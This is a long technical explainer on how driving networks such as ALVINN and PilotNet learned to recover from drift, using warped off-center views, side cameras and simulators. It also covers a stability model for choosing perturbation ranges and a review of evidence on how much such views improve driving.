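These labels also don't describe a path that any car could drive, because the line begins beside the car instead of in front of it. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) make this point about their own labels in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, noting that an expert driver would not follow such a line to recover. They trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and rendered off-center views with a second camera that was up to 1 m to the side and turned by up to 5 degrees. The label for each view was the original set of points in the lane center, converted to the second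 camera's position. The controller brings the car back by steering toward a point on the predicted path.

For networks that predict a path, the lookahead distance is set in the controller instead of the training label. In the CARLA study, the controller for these networks aims at a point at least 3.5 m away. Engineers can change that number, or adapt the controller to a heavier car, without retraining the network. Path-predicting networks learn from off-center views where the lane is when the car is in the wrong place, whereas an ALVINN network learned from them how to steer back.

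A path label excludes speed only if its points are evenly spaced in distance, as PilotNet's are. Many driving networks predict where the car will be at fixed times, so their points also encode how fast it will go. When the car is about to stop, all the points fall in one place and no longer indicate a steering direction. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two formats in towns not used in training. With points at fixed distances and a separate speed prediction, collisions with static objects such as poles fell from 0.10 to 0.02 per kilometer, which the researchers take as a sign of better steering. The overall driving score hardly changed (from 49 to 50), partly because collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 0.83 per kilometer.

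Path labels take more work to make than steering labels. A steering label required only the driver's own steering and a short calculation, which suited ALVINN because it had to learn a road in four minutes. For PilotNet's path labels, people had to mark the lane edges in the recordings, and other people checked their work. Splitting the job between a network and a controller also makes failures harder to interpret. Bojarski and colleagues report that making the controller follow the predicted path more faithfully exposed errors in the network's predictions, which could temporarily make the whole system drive worse.

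A view from half a meter left of center could mean that the car has drifted or that it has just begun to move into the left lane, and the driver's intention can't be determined from a steering rule or a lane centerline. Pure pursuit treats every such view as drift. It also assumes that the driver will hold the current arc for the next 2–3 seconds, which is wrong at the entrance to a bend. For the 2016 network, NVIDIA used only recordings in which the driver was staying in a lane, so "return to the lane" was always a reasonable label. The 2020 version predicts seven paths for each image, including one for staying in the lane and others for the first and second halves of a lane change, exits, and forks. A navigation system outside the network chooses which path the car should follow.

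## What did side cameras add in PilotNet?

ALVINN learned from a single camera, so software had to make every off-center view from an image taken at the van's actual position. NVIDIA put three cameras side by side on its data-collection car. The driver kept the middle one near the lane center while the other two recorded the road from further left and right, so the driver didn't have to swerve to collect off-center images.

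### From two cameras to three

DAVE-2 is named after DAVE, a robot truck about 50 cm long that the US defense research agency DARPA began funding in 2003. Urs Muller and Beat Flepp worked on DAVE and later formed the core of the PilotNet team. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes how the truck learned to steer around obstacles from 95,000 pairs of images recorded while a person drove it by remote control.

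DAVE's two cameras had a different purpose from PilotNet's three. DAVE's were 11 cm apart, and its network received both images at once, so it could learn to judge distance from the differences between them. The truck therefore needed both cameras whenever it drove.

DAVE's examples of recovery came from the way its operator drove. The operator went straight ahead until an obstacle was close, then steered around it, and the researchers cut out the stretches spent positioning the truck for a run. Pomerleau had rejected a similar scheme for the Navlab, but it was more practical in parks and backyards with a truck that one person could carry. Even so, Bojarski and colleagues reported that DAVE averaged only about 20 m between crashes in complex surroundings.

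### Which camera took the picture?

In their first experiment, the NVIDIA group attached three GoPro cameras to the left, center and right of a car's hood with suction cups and recorded video as the car drove along a road. They then trained a network to identify which camera had taken each image, a task that involved no steering. In their 2020 report, Bojarski and colleagues write that the network learned to do this, which gave them confidence to try something harder.

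To tell the cameras apart, a network has to detect something in the image that changes with sideways position, and it needs the same information to correct an offset. The geometry makes telling them apart fairly easy. If the cameras were half a meter apart and 1 m above the road, the lane lines would move sideways by half a column for every row below the horizon, or 20 columns at 40 rows down.

But the network could also have succeeded without using the road. The car's hood would appear in a different part of each image, and individual cameras differ, as DAVE's two did in white balance, brightness and contrast. The experiment showed that the images from the three cameras were distinguishable, but a test on a road with the cameras swapped would have given stronger evidence.

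The group then moved the cameras to a roof rack, which kept their positions more consistent, and began recording a Ford Focus's steering with a dongle and a smartphone. To match the images to the steering data, they held the phone's clock in front of the cameras at the start of each session.

### Two real views and many warped ones

By the time of the 2016 paper, the three cameras were behind the windshield. The method worked as follows:

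1. All three cameras recorded at the same moment, along with the driver's steering.
2. The left and right images served as real views from a car that was too far left or too far right by the distance between the cameras.
3. For shifts between the cameras, and for all rotations, software applied a flat-ground warp to the image from the nearest camera.
4. Each off-center view received a recovery label based on the two-second rule.
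5. When the trained network drove, it received images from the center camera only.

PilotNet was trained on every image as if it came from the center camera, with the steering label corrected for the camera's actual position. Only the data-collection cars therefore needed the side cameras.

The side cameras also improved the warped views, because the software didn't have to move the viewpoint as far. The 2016 paper doesn't give the spacing, so suppose the cameras are 0.5 m apart and we want a view from 0.4 m to the right of center. The software would have to move the viewpoint 0.4 m from the center camera, but only 0.1 m from the right camera. With this spacing, no position between the outer cameras is more than 0.25 m from a camera.

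A shorter warp means less distortion of anything that stands up from the road. Take the image format of a later PilotNet version, which was 209 pixels wide and covered 53 degrees, so f ≈ 210 pixels. If the camera moves 0.4 m to the right, a pole 10 m ahead should move left in the image by

210 × 0.4/10 = 8.4 pixels

along its whole height. The flat-ground warp moves the foot of the pole by that much but leaves everything above the horizon where it was, so the pole leans by 8.4 pixels. If the software starts from the right camera instead, the pole leans the other way by 210 × 0.1/10 = 2.1 pixels.

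### What a real side view contains

In an image taken directly from a side camera, everything appears in the correct position for its distance, including poles, parked cars and slopes, so nothing leans this way.

A side camera also shows what a driver in its position could see behind other objects. Suppose a van is parked 10 m ahead, with its left edge 2 m to the right of the center camera. A camera half a meter further left can see an extra strip behind the van, 1 m wide at a distance of 30 m. The center image contains no pixels for that strip, so software that warps the image can only stretch or copy something else into the gap. The same is true at the edge of the image, where Pomerleau had to guess the missing values. NVIDIA's cameras recorded more of the scene than the network received, which gave the warp some margin.

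A second real viewpoint also helps check the warp. NVIDIA built a tool for this. They moved a camera between two known positions, applied the transformation and subtracted one image from the other. If the result was close to zero everywhere, the transformation was working.

Side cameras record views from only two offsets from the car, although the driver's own wandering spreads these out a little. If the driver typically deviates by 20 cm, a camera mounted 0.5 m to the right would mostly record views from 0.3 to 0.7 m right of the lane center. The side images also contain no deliberate rotations, but software can add these with little error because simulating a rotation doesn't require assuming that the ground is flat.

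The motion between images is harder to supply. A car moves sideways as it drifts half a meter to the right and again as it returns, but the video from a side camera shows a car traveling steadily along the lane at the wrong offset. This didn't affect PilotNet, which steered from single images. A network that takes in several successive images would learn to recover using sequences unlike the ones its own drifting produces.

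LeCun and colleagues had a separate reason for giving DAVE's network images from only one moment at a time. Successive images would show how sharply the vehicle was already turning. Because human steering changes slowly, the network could then predict the next command well just by repeating the current one, and they expected a robot that did this to turn in circles.

Differences between cameras could also cause trouble in training. Under the nearest-camera rule, images from the left camera are nearly always labeled with steering to the right. A network could learn to steer right whenever it detects that camera's color balance, which would be useless when driving with the center camera. Later versions of PilotNet chose a camera at random for each training example, mainly to vary the warp's distortions. This would also have weakened the link between camera and label.

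### The network and its 72 hours of driving

The 2016 network had nine layers. The first normalized the image, the next five were convolutional, and the last three were fully connected, like the layers in ALVINN. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, here 5 by 5 or 3 by 3, across the whole image. Because these filters are reused, the network had about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable parameters, whereas every connection in ALVINN had its own weight.

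Most of the 72 hours of driving was recorded in central New Jersey, with some highway driving recorded in four other states. The drives included tunnels, unpaved roads and residential streets with parked cars, and took place in sun, rain, fog and snow, by day and night. NVIDIA asked the drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual.

The group took ten images per second from the lane-keeping stretches, because consecutive frames at a higher rate would have been nearly identical. Seventy-two hours at that rate would be 2.6 million images per camera, before removing lane changes and turns. The group also included extra images from curves, for the same reason that Pomerleau balanced ALVINN's buffer.

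### Three cameras on a hiker's head

PilotNet's side cameras captured real shifts, and software simulated the rotations. A Swiss project did the reverse. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognize a trail's direction so that a small drone could follow it.

A hiker wore three cameras on a headband, one facing forward and the others turned 30 degrees to the left and right, and kept the forward camera pointing along the trail. Hoveidar-Sefid and Jenkin explain in *Autonomous Trail Following using a Pre-trained Deep Neural Network* that each image got its label from the camera that took it. The forward camera's images meant "go straight", the left camera's meant "turn right" and the right camera's meant "turn left", so nobody had to record any steering or calculate a recovery label. This is NVIDIA's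 camera-classification task with the cameras turned instead of shifted, but here the answer could steer a vehicle.

The hikes produced eight hours of video from 7 km of trails, and the team trained the network on more than 17,000 images. Huber reports in *Drones Learn To Search Forest Trails for Lost People* that the network chose the right label 85% of the time on a trail not used in training, compared with 82% for people given the same task.

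Society for Science's *Lost in the woods?* reports that the drone could follow wide trails for a few hundred meters at a time but crashed on narrow ones where trees stood close to the middle. The drone performed worse in the forest than in the laboratory, and Giusti blamed part of the difference on its camera, which took poorer images than the GoPros on the headband.

Another NVIDIA group, in Redmond, identified a weakness in training a network only on images from turned cameras (Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues, 2017, *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*). A drone flying parallel to the trail but close to its edge is facing the right way, so the network will classify the view as "straight" and the drone will continue along the edge until it hits a branch.

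To train their network, TrailNet, the researchers mounted three cameras half a meter apart on a 1 m bar and drove it along the middle of several trails on a Segway. TrailNet learned headings from the Swiss images and sideways offsets from the new ones. Its controller summed two corrections, a turn of up to 10 degrees for heading error and another of up to 10 degrees for offset. ALVINN's recovery labels were also roughly the sum of a heading correction and an offset correction.

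The three cameras on the bar each had a 120-degree field of view. The team could crop three 60-degree views from each camera's image, facing left, straight ahead and right. This gave nine combinations of position and heading, all from real images and without assuming flat ground. The team eventually found that the three straight-ahead views were enough for learning the offsets.

The researchers tested five networks on a six-turn, 250 m trail absent from the training data, and measured the share of time the networks ran without a human taking over to prevent a collision. They measured accuracy separately, on the Swiss recordings.

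| Network | Categories | Accuracy on recordings | Time without human override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giusti and colleagues' design | 3 (heading only) | 79% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 6 (heading and offset) | 92% | 88% |
| Reduced AlexNet | 6 | 81% | 97% |
| SqueezeNet | 6 | 86% | 98% |
| TrailNet | 6 | 84% | 100% |

All four networks that had learned offsets flew better than the Swiss design, which had not. But the Swiss design was also much smaller than TrailNet, and the test covered only one trail. ResNet-18 was the most accurate network on recordings but the second worst in flight.

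In another test, Smolyanskiy and colleagues turned the drone off course for two seconds at three places along a straight trail. TrailNet quickly brought it back each time. The Swiss network was slow to recover, and a ResNet-18 trained only on headings hardly corrected at all. The lack of offset views can't fully explain the ResNet-18's result, because a network trained on headings should at least have straightened the drone. The team had found that networks too confident in "straight" turned too late. They trained TrailNet to be less confident, and the test doesn't separate the effect of that change from that of the side cameras.

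### A second camera in a simulator

A simulator can put a camera anywhere, so it isn't limited to two fixed offsets. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues added a second camera that moved to a new random position and angle at every step. During training, its image replaced the ordinary one half the time. The simulator drew each view from its 3D model of the town, so the perspective was correct and nothing was missing.

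In towns the network had not trained on, the extra camera reduced collisions with static objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometer. The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 43 to 49, but scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs. In the training towns, the score rose from 57 to 66, with less variation.

These networks also received map positions in the lane center, about 30 m apart on average, and tended to steer toward the next one. Another version received only commands such as "turn right". It completed 56% of its routes without the extra camera and 54% with it. A network with map positions but no extra camera completed 84%. The extra camera made the car less likely to hit poles beside the lane but did not keep it on its route. This is less surprising because the route errors included wrong turns, which a network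 can't learn to avoid from a view 1 m to the side.

### Side views in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still uses side-camera recordings, but seldom as PilotNet did. The most similar uses are in teaching and small-scale projects. *Multi-model approach for autonomous driving* (2026), for example, uses the kind of data that Udacity's driving simulator records, which has left, center and right images for each steering value.

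*DriveSuprim* (2025) uses a car's front-left and front-right cameras to imitate rotations. It picks a random angle, slides the view across the combined images from the front cameras, and turns the human driver's path by the same angle in the opposite direction. The side cameras supply real pixels for the part of the scene that a turned front camera would see, but the method doesn't imitate sideways shifts.

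Newer systems tend to generate the views from shifted positions. *RAP* (2025) adds sideways and lengthwise offsets to a recorded path and redraws the scene along the altered path from a simplified 3D model. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) inserts temporary drifts into recorded paths and pairs each drift with a corrective maneuver. Both methods alter a whole stretch of driving, so the training data can include the sideways motion that PilotNet's side cameras could not record.

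*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) cites PilotNet as a forerunner but deliberately adds no synthetic recovery examples. Its demonstrations start from randomly varied positions, which gives a limited number of unusual views.

Side cameras are also poorly suited to networks that drive with several cameras. PilotNet drove with one, so one extra camera could show the view from a displaced car. A network that drives with six cameras around the car would need six more for each offset, to capture every view from the displaced position.

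## How far off center must the training views reach?

Pomerleau twice changed how far he shifted and rotated the training images. In the first version of live training, he shifted each image in steps of 0.25 m, up to 1.75 m to either side, and didn't rotate it. In the version he presented in 1990, the software drew shifts at random from within ±1.25 m and rotations from within ±6 degrees. In his thesis, he kept the rotation range but cut the shifts to ±0.6 m. He writes only that he found the final values by trial.

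The limited range of turns ALVINN could output may partly explain how far its training images were shifted. At 5 miles per hour, with a lookahead of 5.6 m, a van on a straight road needs a turn with a 30 m radius to recover from a shift of 0.53 m, and that was usually the sharpest turn the thesis network could represent. A shift of 1.75 m would need a radius of about 10 m. For the earlier ranges of shifts, Pomerleau presumably used a longer lookahead or labeled the images with gentler turns than his later rule would give.

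### From half a meter to four meters

For PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues drew the shifts and rotations from normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero. The standard deviations were twice those they had measured in human drivers.

In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018) also used normal distributions. Working with the car-parts maker Valeo, they applied a flat-ground warp to more than 200 hours of driving around Paris.

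Two other groups could produce off-center views without warping photographs. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a Waymo network whose input is a map of the scene drawn from above, so they could move the car on the map. Müller, Casser and colleagues (2018), in *A Photo-Realistic Simulator for Computer Vision Applications*, rendered each view in Sim4CV, a simulator they had built on a game engine.

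| Project | Sideways shift | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ALVINN, first live version | ±1.75 m, in steps | none |
| ALVINN, 1990 | ±1.25 m | ±6° |
| ALVINN, 1992 thesis | ±0.6 m | ±6° |
| PilotNet, 2016 | normal, twice the human deviation | normal, twice the human deviation |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | normal, standard deviation 0.45 m | normal, standard deviation 5° |
| ChauffeurNet | ±0.5 m | ±60° |
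| Sim4CV | ±4 m | ±30° |
| Jaeger and colleagues, in CARLA | ±1 m | ±5° |

ChauffeurNet's network trained on a narrower range of angles than the stated 60 degrees. After moving the car, the software fitted a smooth path through the new position and back to the original route, and it discarded paths that curved too sharply.

NVIDIA's 2016 paper doesn't give the human standard deviation. If it was the 20 cm that Bojarski and colleagues later reported, PilotNet's shifts had a standard deviation of 40 cm, or about 45 cm including the driver's own wandering. Nearly one in five shifted images would then show the view from 60 cm or more off center, compared with about one in 400 images from human driving alone. About one in 40 would be from more than 1 m off center, where NVIDIA's simulator counted a failure.

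The projects also differ in how many off-center views they used. Such views made up 14 of every 15 new examples in ALVINN's buffer, but about half of the training data for the CARLA and Sim4CV networks. Bansal and colleagues gave each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one, to keep the network from learning "a propensity for perturbed driving".

### Too narrow or too wide

If the range is too narrow, the car can drift beyond it, where its network has the same problem as one trained only on good driving. Jaeger and colleagues write that a network learns to recover from errors as large as the perturbations it trained on. It may cope with slightly larger ones without having been trained to. In one test, they forced simulated cars onto the sidewalk. The networks that received map positions in the lane center drove back, but one that received only commands such as "turn right" got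 stuck.

Making the range very wide isn't a safe alternative. Toromanoff and colleagues give three reasons for limiting it.

- **The images get worse.** The distortion grows with the shift. Newer methods that rebuild the scene in 3D still have this trouble. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) reports an image-quality score, on which lower is better, of 12.8 for unshifted views, 52.7 for views from 2 m to the side and 63.8 for views from 3 m.
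- **The label can become wrong.** On a road with several lanes, a large shift makes the car appear to be in the next lane. The label still tells it to return to the original one, although a car in that position should normally stay where it is.
- **Some views never occur.** At most ordinary speeds, the car would leave the road before its heading was 5 degrees off.

The last point depends heavily on speed. At 25 m/s, a car pointing 5 degrees off course moves sideways at 2.2 m/s and covers 0.9 m in 0.4 seconds. At 5 miles per hour, moving that far sideways takes 4.6 seconds, so a slow van could easily reach such a heading and still be on the road. Toromanoff and colleagues also didn't apply their own limit strictly, since a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees puts about a third of the rotations beyond it.

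Sim4CV could use shifts of up to ±4 m because it avoided the first two problems. The simulator rendered every view correctly, and the labels always led to the right-hand lane. Its lanes were 4 m wide, so the largest shift to the left put the car in the middle of the other lane.

### The robot that could correct only one kind of error

NVIDIA's Husky robot kept drifting off its path until the team added rotated views to the training data. The team had collected the training images with their Ford Focus, and they mounted the Husky's cameras at about the height of a car's windshield camera. The Husky turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the team found by trial which speeds matched each steering command.

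Bojarski and colleagues made the rotated views by shifting every pixel left or right by the same amount, and they paired each view with corrective steering. Adding these views fixed the problem, which is fairly good evidence that rotations matter.

However, ALVINN's first live version also trained without rotations, and Pomerleau reports that its networks drove for up to half a mile at up to 20 miles per hour. Müller and colleagues found that using only rotations could work too, and it was their best option when they used a fixed set of extra views instead of random ones.

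### How accurate must the network be?

Pomerleau chose his range by trial, and NVIDIA's papers don't derive one either. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It assumes a straight road, small angles and no delay between the image and the steering. The car drives at speed v, its offset from the lane center is y, and its heading differs from the road's direction by θ. The network copies the pure pursuit labels except for an error e, measured as curvature (1/r).

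For small errors, the label corrects the offset by 2y/l² and the heading by 2θ/l, where l is the lookahead distance. The car therefore follows a curvature of

−2y/l² − 2θ/l + e

The heading changes at v times the curvature, and the offset changes at v times the heading. Writing y′ for the sideways speed and y″ for the sideways acceleration, we get

y″ + (2v/l)·y′ + (2v²/l²)·y = v²·e

The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The offset correction acts as the spring, pulling the car toward the center, and the heading correction acts as a damper that stops the car from swinging back and forth. The damping ratio is 0.71 at any speed, so a car that starts parallel to the lane but off center overshoots the center by about 4% of its starting offset.

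If the network's error is constant, the car settles where the spring balances it:

y = e·l²/2

An error that switches between left and right at the worst possible moments can push the car 1.09 times as far. So for a car that starts in the center, the training views reach far enough if

1.09 × |e| × l²/2 < the largest shift in the training data

We can measure the network's error only on views like those it trained on. The measurement stays valid as long as the error is small enough to keep the car within the range of those views. A larger error may take the car outside that range, where nothing limits how badly the network steers.

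The heading has to stay within its range as well, and its worst value is about 0.67 × l × |e| radians. These are the largest errors allowed by the ranges in Pomerleau's thesis:

| To stay within | 5 mph (l = 5.6 m) | 25 m/s (l = 62.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m of the center | 0.035 per meter | 0.00028 per meter |
| 6° of the road's direction | 0.028 per meter | 0.0025 per meter |

At 5 miles per hour, the car would reach the heading limit first, and the network could steer along an arc with a 36 m radius instead of going straight and still keep the car within the range. At 25 m/s, or 56 miles per hour, the offset is the tighter limit, and even an arc with a radius of about 3.5 km could take the car outside the range. The heading would be off by less than 0.7 degrees when the car left the range, so most of the ±6 degrees is unnecessary on a straight highway.

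In the earlier example, a car driving at 25 m/s drifted 2.4 m off course in fourteen seconds because of a constant error of 0.00004 per meter. In the model, if the network has learned the recovery labels, the same error leaves the car about 8 cm from the center, however long it drives.

### Why ALVINN could manage without rotations

If a network corrected only its offset and not its heading, the car would reach the center at an angle, overshoot, and weave from side to side indefinitely. Further errors could make the swings larger, so no range of shifts would be wide enough. This fits what happened to the Husky.

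However, a network doesn't measure offset directly. It has to judge it from where the road appears in the image, and a heading error also moves the road. Suppose the network looks at the road a distance Z ahead. If the car points θ in the wrong direction, the road there appears Z·θ to one side, and the network steers as if the car had shifted by that much. It therefore corrects its heading without ever having trained on a rotated view. The damping ratio becomes

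0.71 × Z/l

If Z equals the lookahead distance, the network drives just as if it had learned both corrections. If the network relies on parts of the road much closer than that, the car weaves.

This may be why shifts alone were enough for ALVINN. At 4 miles per hour, a lookahead of 2–3 seconds is only 3.6–5.4 m, and much of the road in its camera image was at least that far away. The Husky's network had learned from a car driving on roads, so its labels may have been based on a lookahead of tens of meters. If the network steered mainly by nearby road edges, it would have had little damping. This is a guess, because NVIDIA doesn't say what lookahead the labels used or which part of the image the network relied on.

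Conversely, a network trained only on rotations will respond to a shift, because a shift also moves the road in the image. This may have helped Müller and colleagues' network when its extra views were only rotations.

### Steering between the output units

Neighboring units among ALVINN's 30 outputs differed in curvature by about 0.0034 per meter if the outermost units represented turns with a 20 m radius, or by about 0.0023 per meter if that radius was 30 m.

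On the 20 m scale, a van at 5 miles per hour could be wrong by eight units and still stay within the range of its training views, but at 25 m/s it could be wrong by only a twelfth of a unit.

If ALVINN had steered in the direction of its most active unit, its command would have been wrong by half a unit, or 0.0017 per meter, whenever the correct direction lay halfway between two units. If that error persisted, it would put the van 3 cm off center at 5 miles per hour, 0.4 m at 20 and 3.4 m at 56. ALVINN avoided this rounding error because it steered by the position of its output hill, which could lie between two units. In the early versions, that position was the hill's center of mass, which Pomerleau chose over the most active unit to allow finer steering corrections.

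Interpolation removes the rounding error, but the network can still put the hill in the wrong place. On the 66 test images in his thesis, Pomerleau measured an average difference of 0.00297 per meter between the network's steering and the driver's. That is about a tenth of the model's limit at 5 miles per hour, but ten times its limit at 25 m/s.

ALVINN nevertheless drove on highways at 55 miles per hour. The test images came from a single-lane road, so a network trained on a highway may have made much smaller errors. Some of the measured difference also came from the driver's own inconsistency. The condition also assumes the worst-case timing, but errors that change direction quickly mostly cancel out. At 25 m/s, an error that swings from left to right and back once a second moves the car less than a hundredth as far as a constant error of the same size.

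### The same range with a different controller

The permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the lookahead distance, so halving the lookahead lets the network make errors four times as large. But the car then turns back more sharply, and delays do more harm. In the model, a delay of about half the lookahead time, or 1.3 seconds for a lookahead of 2.5 seconds, makes the car unstable, and then no range of training views is wide enough. ALVINN's early version processed 25 images per second, so computing used little of that time, but the steering mechanism added its own delay.

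When a network predicts a path, its error is a distance instead of a curvature. If the whole path is 10 cm too far left, a controller that follows it well will keep the car about 10 cm left of center at any speed. Such a network doesn't need the extreme steering precision that ALVINN needed on highways. But if the controller follows the path poorly, the car can leave the range covered by the training views even when every predicted path is correct.

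NVIDIA's choice of twice the human standard deviation doesn't account for the network or the controller. It guarantees views from farther out than people usually drive, but a bad network could drift past them and a very good one might not need them all. In Sim4CV, Müller and colleagues trained their best network on views from up to 4 m away, yet it stayed within half a meter of the ideal line more than 99% of the time. The extra width did little harm because the simulator's views from far off center were as accurate as those from nearby.

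## How much do off-center views improve driving?

The clearest way to measure how much off-center views help is to train two otherwise identical networks, one with those views and one without, and compare how they drive. Pomerleau came close to this test with the Navlab. NVIDIA published no such comparison for PilotNet. Other groups have run the test in driving simulators, where the results range from total failure without the off-center views to hardly any difference.

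### Three networks on a bicycle path

Pomerleau trained three networks on a 150 m stretch of a paved, single-lane bicycle path. The stretch ended in a long right-hand bend. Each network then drove a van at 4 miles per hour along a different 100 m stretch, which had a straight section and bends in both directions. He measured by hand how far the van was from the center of the path.

| Training data | Average position | Standard deviation |
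|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | drove off the right side | – |
| Camera images and off-center views | 28.9 cm right of center | 62.7 cm |
| Camera images, off-center views and buffer | 2.7 cm right of center | 14.8 cm |

All three networks had the same number of training presentations. The second therefore trained on only a fifteenth as many real images as the first, and the third on even fewer, so extra data can't explain why the second and third drove better.

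However, Pomerleau didn't test a network that had the buffer but no off-center views. He explains that the first network failed because it had overlearned the right-hand bend at the end of its training. A buffer alone might have kept it on the path for all 100 m, or made it drift off more slowly. The results show that the two techniques work well together and that the buffer helps a lot once the off-center views are there, but not how much the views achieve alone.

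The second network also pulled to the right but stayed on the path, so its steering error can be estimated. In the earlier model of a network that has learned its recovery labels, a constant steering error e leaves the van e·l²/2 off center, where l is the lookahead distance. At 4 miles per hour and a lookahead of 2.5 seconds, l is about 4.5 m, so its offset of 28.9 cm corresponds to an error of 0.029 per meter, like steering along an arc with a 35 m radius on a straight path. With the same error and no corrections, the van would be a meter off center after about 8 m. The estimate is crude because it ignores the bends and assumes that the network had learned the labels properly.

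If the van's offsets followed a bell curve, their large standard deviation means that it spent more than a third of the run over 0.6 m from the center, the largest shift in the thesis version of the training. The van still followed the path to the end, so the network may have coped with positions somewhat outside its training range. Alternatively, Pomerleau may have run this test with one of his earlier, wider ranges.

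He describes the change from the second network to the third as a 423% improvement in accuracy. That figure is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the spread fell by about three quarters.

In a separate test on the same stretch, Pomerleau compared a network trained with both techniques to a human driver. Over three runs at 5 miles per hour, the network averaged 1.6 cm right of center, with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. The person averaged 4.0 cm right of center, with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm. He concludes that the person steered more consistently but misjudged where the middle of the van was. The two were nearly equal in root-mean-square distance from the center, which combines average offset and spread: 7.4 cm for the network and 6.8 cm for the person.

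In this second test, the network's standard deviation was half that of the third network in the first test. Pomerleau attributes the improvement to fewer fallen leaves on the path. If leaves can make that much difference, results from different days are hard to compare. The gap between the second and third networks in the first test was larger, more than a factor of four, but he seems to have made only one run with each.

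### How to drive on a recorded video

A hundred meters of bicycle path is a small test, but long road tests are slow, risky and hard to repeat. NVIDIA therefore tested PilotNet first by resimulation, which alters recorded video at each step to match where the network has steered. The 2016 version, which Bojarski and colleagues describe, worked like this:

1. People marked the position of the lane center in every frame of a recorded drive.
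2. The simulator took the first frame, corrected it for any distance between the human driver and the lane center, and gave it to the network.
3. The network returned a steering command.
4. A mathematical model of the car used this command, along with the human driver's recorded one, to calculate the simulated car's new position and heading.
5. The simulator took the next frame and applied a flat-ground warp to show the road from that position. It gave the result to the network, and the cycle repeated.
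6. If the simulated car got more than 1 m from the lane center, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the center, pointing the right way.

The test recordings covered about 100 miles and three hours of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey, on highways, local roads and residential streets. To turn the number of interventions into a score, the group assumed that a real one would take six seconds, enough for a person to take over, re-center the car and switch the system back on:

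autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Their example is a network that needs 10 interventions in 600 seconds:

(1 − 10 × 6/600) × 100% = 90%

The percentage can make the driving sound better than it is. A person would have to take the wheel once a minute at 90% and once every five minutes at 98%.

The later version, the Augmented Resimulator, counted a failure whenever a wheel touched a lane boundary. Bojarski and colleagues explain that a fixed limit on the car's distance from the human path works badly on very wide roads, or where the person didn't drive in the middle. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.7 m highway lane touches the boundary when it is 0.9 m off center, so the new limit was close to the old one on highways.

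They also replaced autonomy with the mean distance between failures, which is the distance driven divided by the number of failures. This measure is more useful for good networks because autonomy barely changes as they improve. Going from one intervention every 50 minutes to one every 500 raises autonomy only from 99.8% to 99.98%, but at a steady speed it increases the distance between failures tenfold.

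Resimulation uses real road textures and glare, and it can replay the exact situation in which a network failed on the road. But it can't show a turn that the recorded car didn't take, and if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded path, the video no longer contains enough of the scene to recreate what the simulated car would see.

Resimulation could also exaggerate how much off-center views help on a real road, because it makes its test images with the same kind of warp that made many of the training images. A network trained only on unaltered images would face both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distortions in the test. The shared warp misled NVIDIA in 2019, when resimulation scores kept rising while driving on the road became less stable.

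### What PilotNet's road results measure

In road tests, the group measured autonomy as the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. On a typical drive in 2016 from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, that share was about 98%. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without anyone taking over.

The parkway drive is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that early PilotNet averaged about 10 km between takeovers in the center lane of that highway. If takeovers happened at random at this rate, about one in five 10-mile drives would have had none.

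By 2020, the average distance between takeovers on highways was about 500 km, excluding places where highways split or merge. The longest road test in the report is a trip of about 1,300 km from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, with one highway takeover. One takeover is too few for a reliable average, but it is consistent with 500 km. The report's chart of how the distance grew over the years uses resimulation, and it is unclear how much real driving contributed to the 500 km figure.

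None of this measures the benefit of off-center views. NVIDIA used them from the start, so they can't account for the fiftyfold increase from 10 to 500 km, except to the extent that the group improved how it made and labeled them. Much else changed over those years:

- The training data grew from a few hours of driving to millions of frames, including recordings from Japan and Europe.
- The network acquired a new design and output a path instead of a steering command.
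- People corrected bad labels, which had made the predicted path jiggle from frame to frame.
- A new way of shrinking the camera image kept more detail in the distance.

The group tested the last of these changes separately, and it increased the distance between failures in resimulation by about 50%. The report says that experiments proved off-center views effective, but it gives no comparable figure for them. The Husky robot test comes closest to a controlled test, but it compared shifts alone with shifts and rotations, so it had no baseline without off-center views.

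### Networks trained with and without extra views

Müller and colleagues made the missing comparison in the Sim4CV simulator by training networks with and without off-center views. The networks learned to predict four points on the road ahead and were tested on four new maps with about 5 km of road in total. The network trained without off-center views drifted out of its lane and failed on every map.

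With one random off-center view for each ordinary image, the car averaged 7.1 cm from the ideal line and was never more than a meter away. Adding more random views neither helped nor hurt.

They also tried using the same fixed set of views for every image. The best of these networks averaged 14.6 cm from the ideal line, although it had trained on twice as many off-center views as the random-view network and 50% more images in total. Random views fill in the positions between the fixed ones, which probably explains much of the difference. But the random views included sideways shifts, while the best fixed set contained only rotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

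Three people drove the same maps with a game steering wheel, and the best averaged 30.2 cm from the ideal line. Each had only one attempt at the test maps, so this is weak evidence of how well people drive real cars.

Müller and colleagues write that random views are an advantage of simulators because they aren't feasible in the real world. This is true of real cameras in fixed positions, but ALVINN and PilotNet both made random views by warping real images, which introduced some distortion.

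The total failure without extra views may also overstate how badly a network trained on human driving would do without them. Software made the ordinary training images by moving the car along the ideal line and pointing it exactly along the road. This gave the network no off-center examples, whereas a human driver who wanders by 20 cm provides some.

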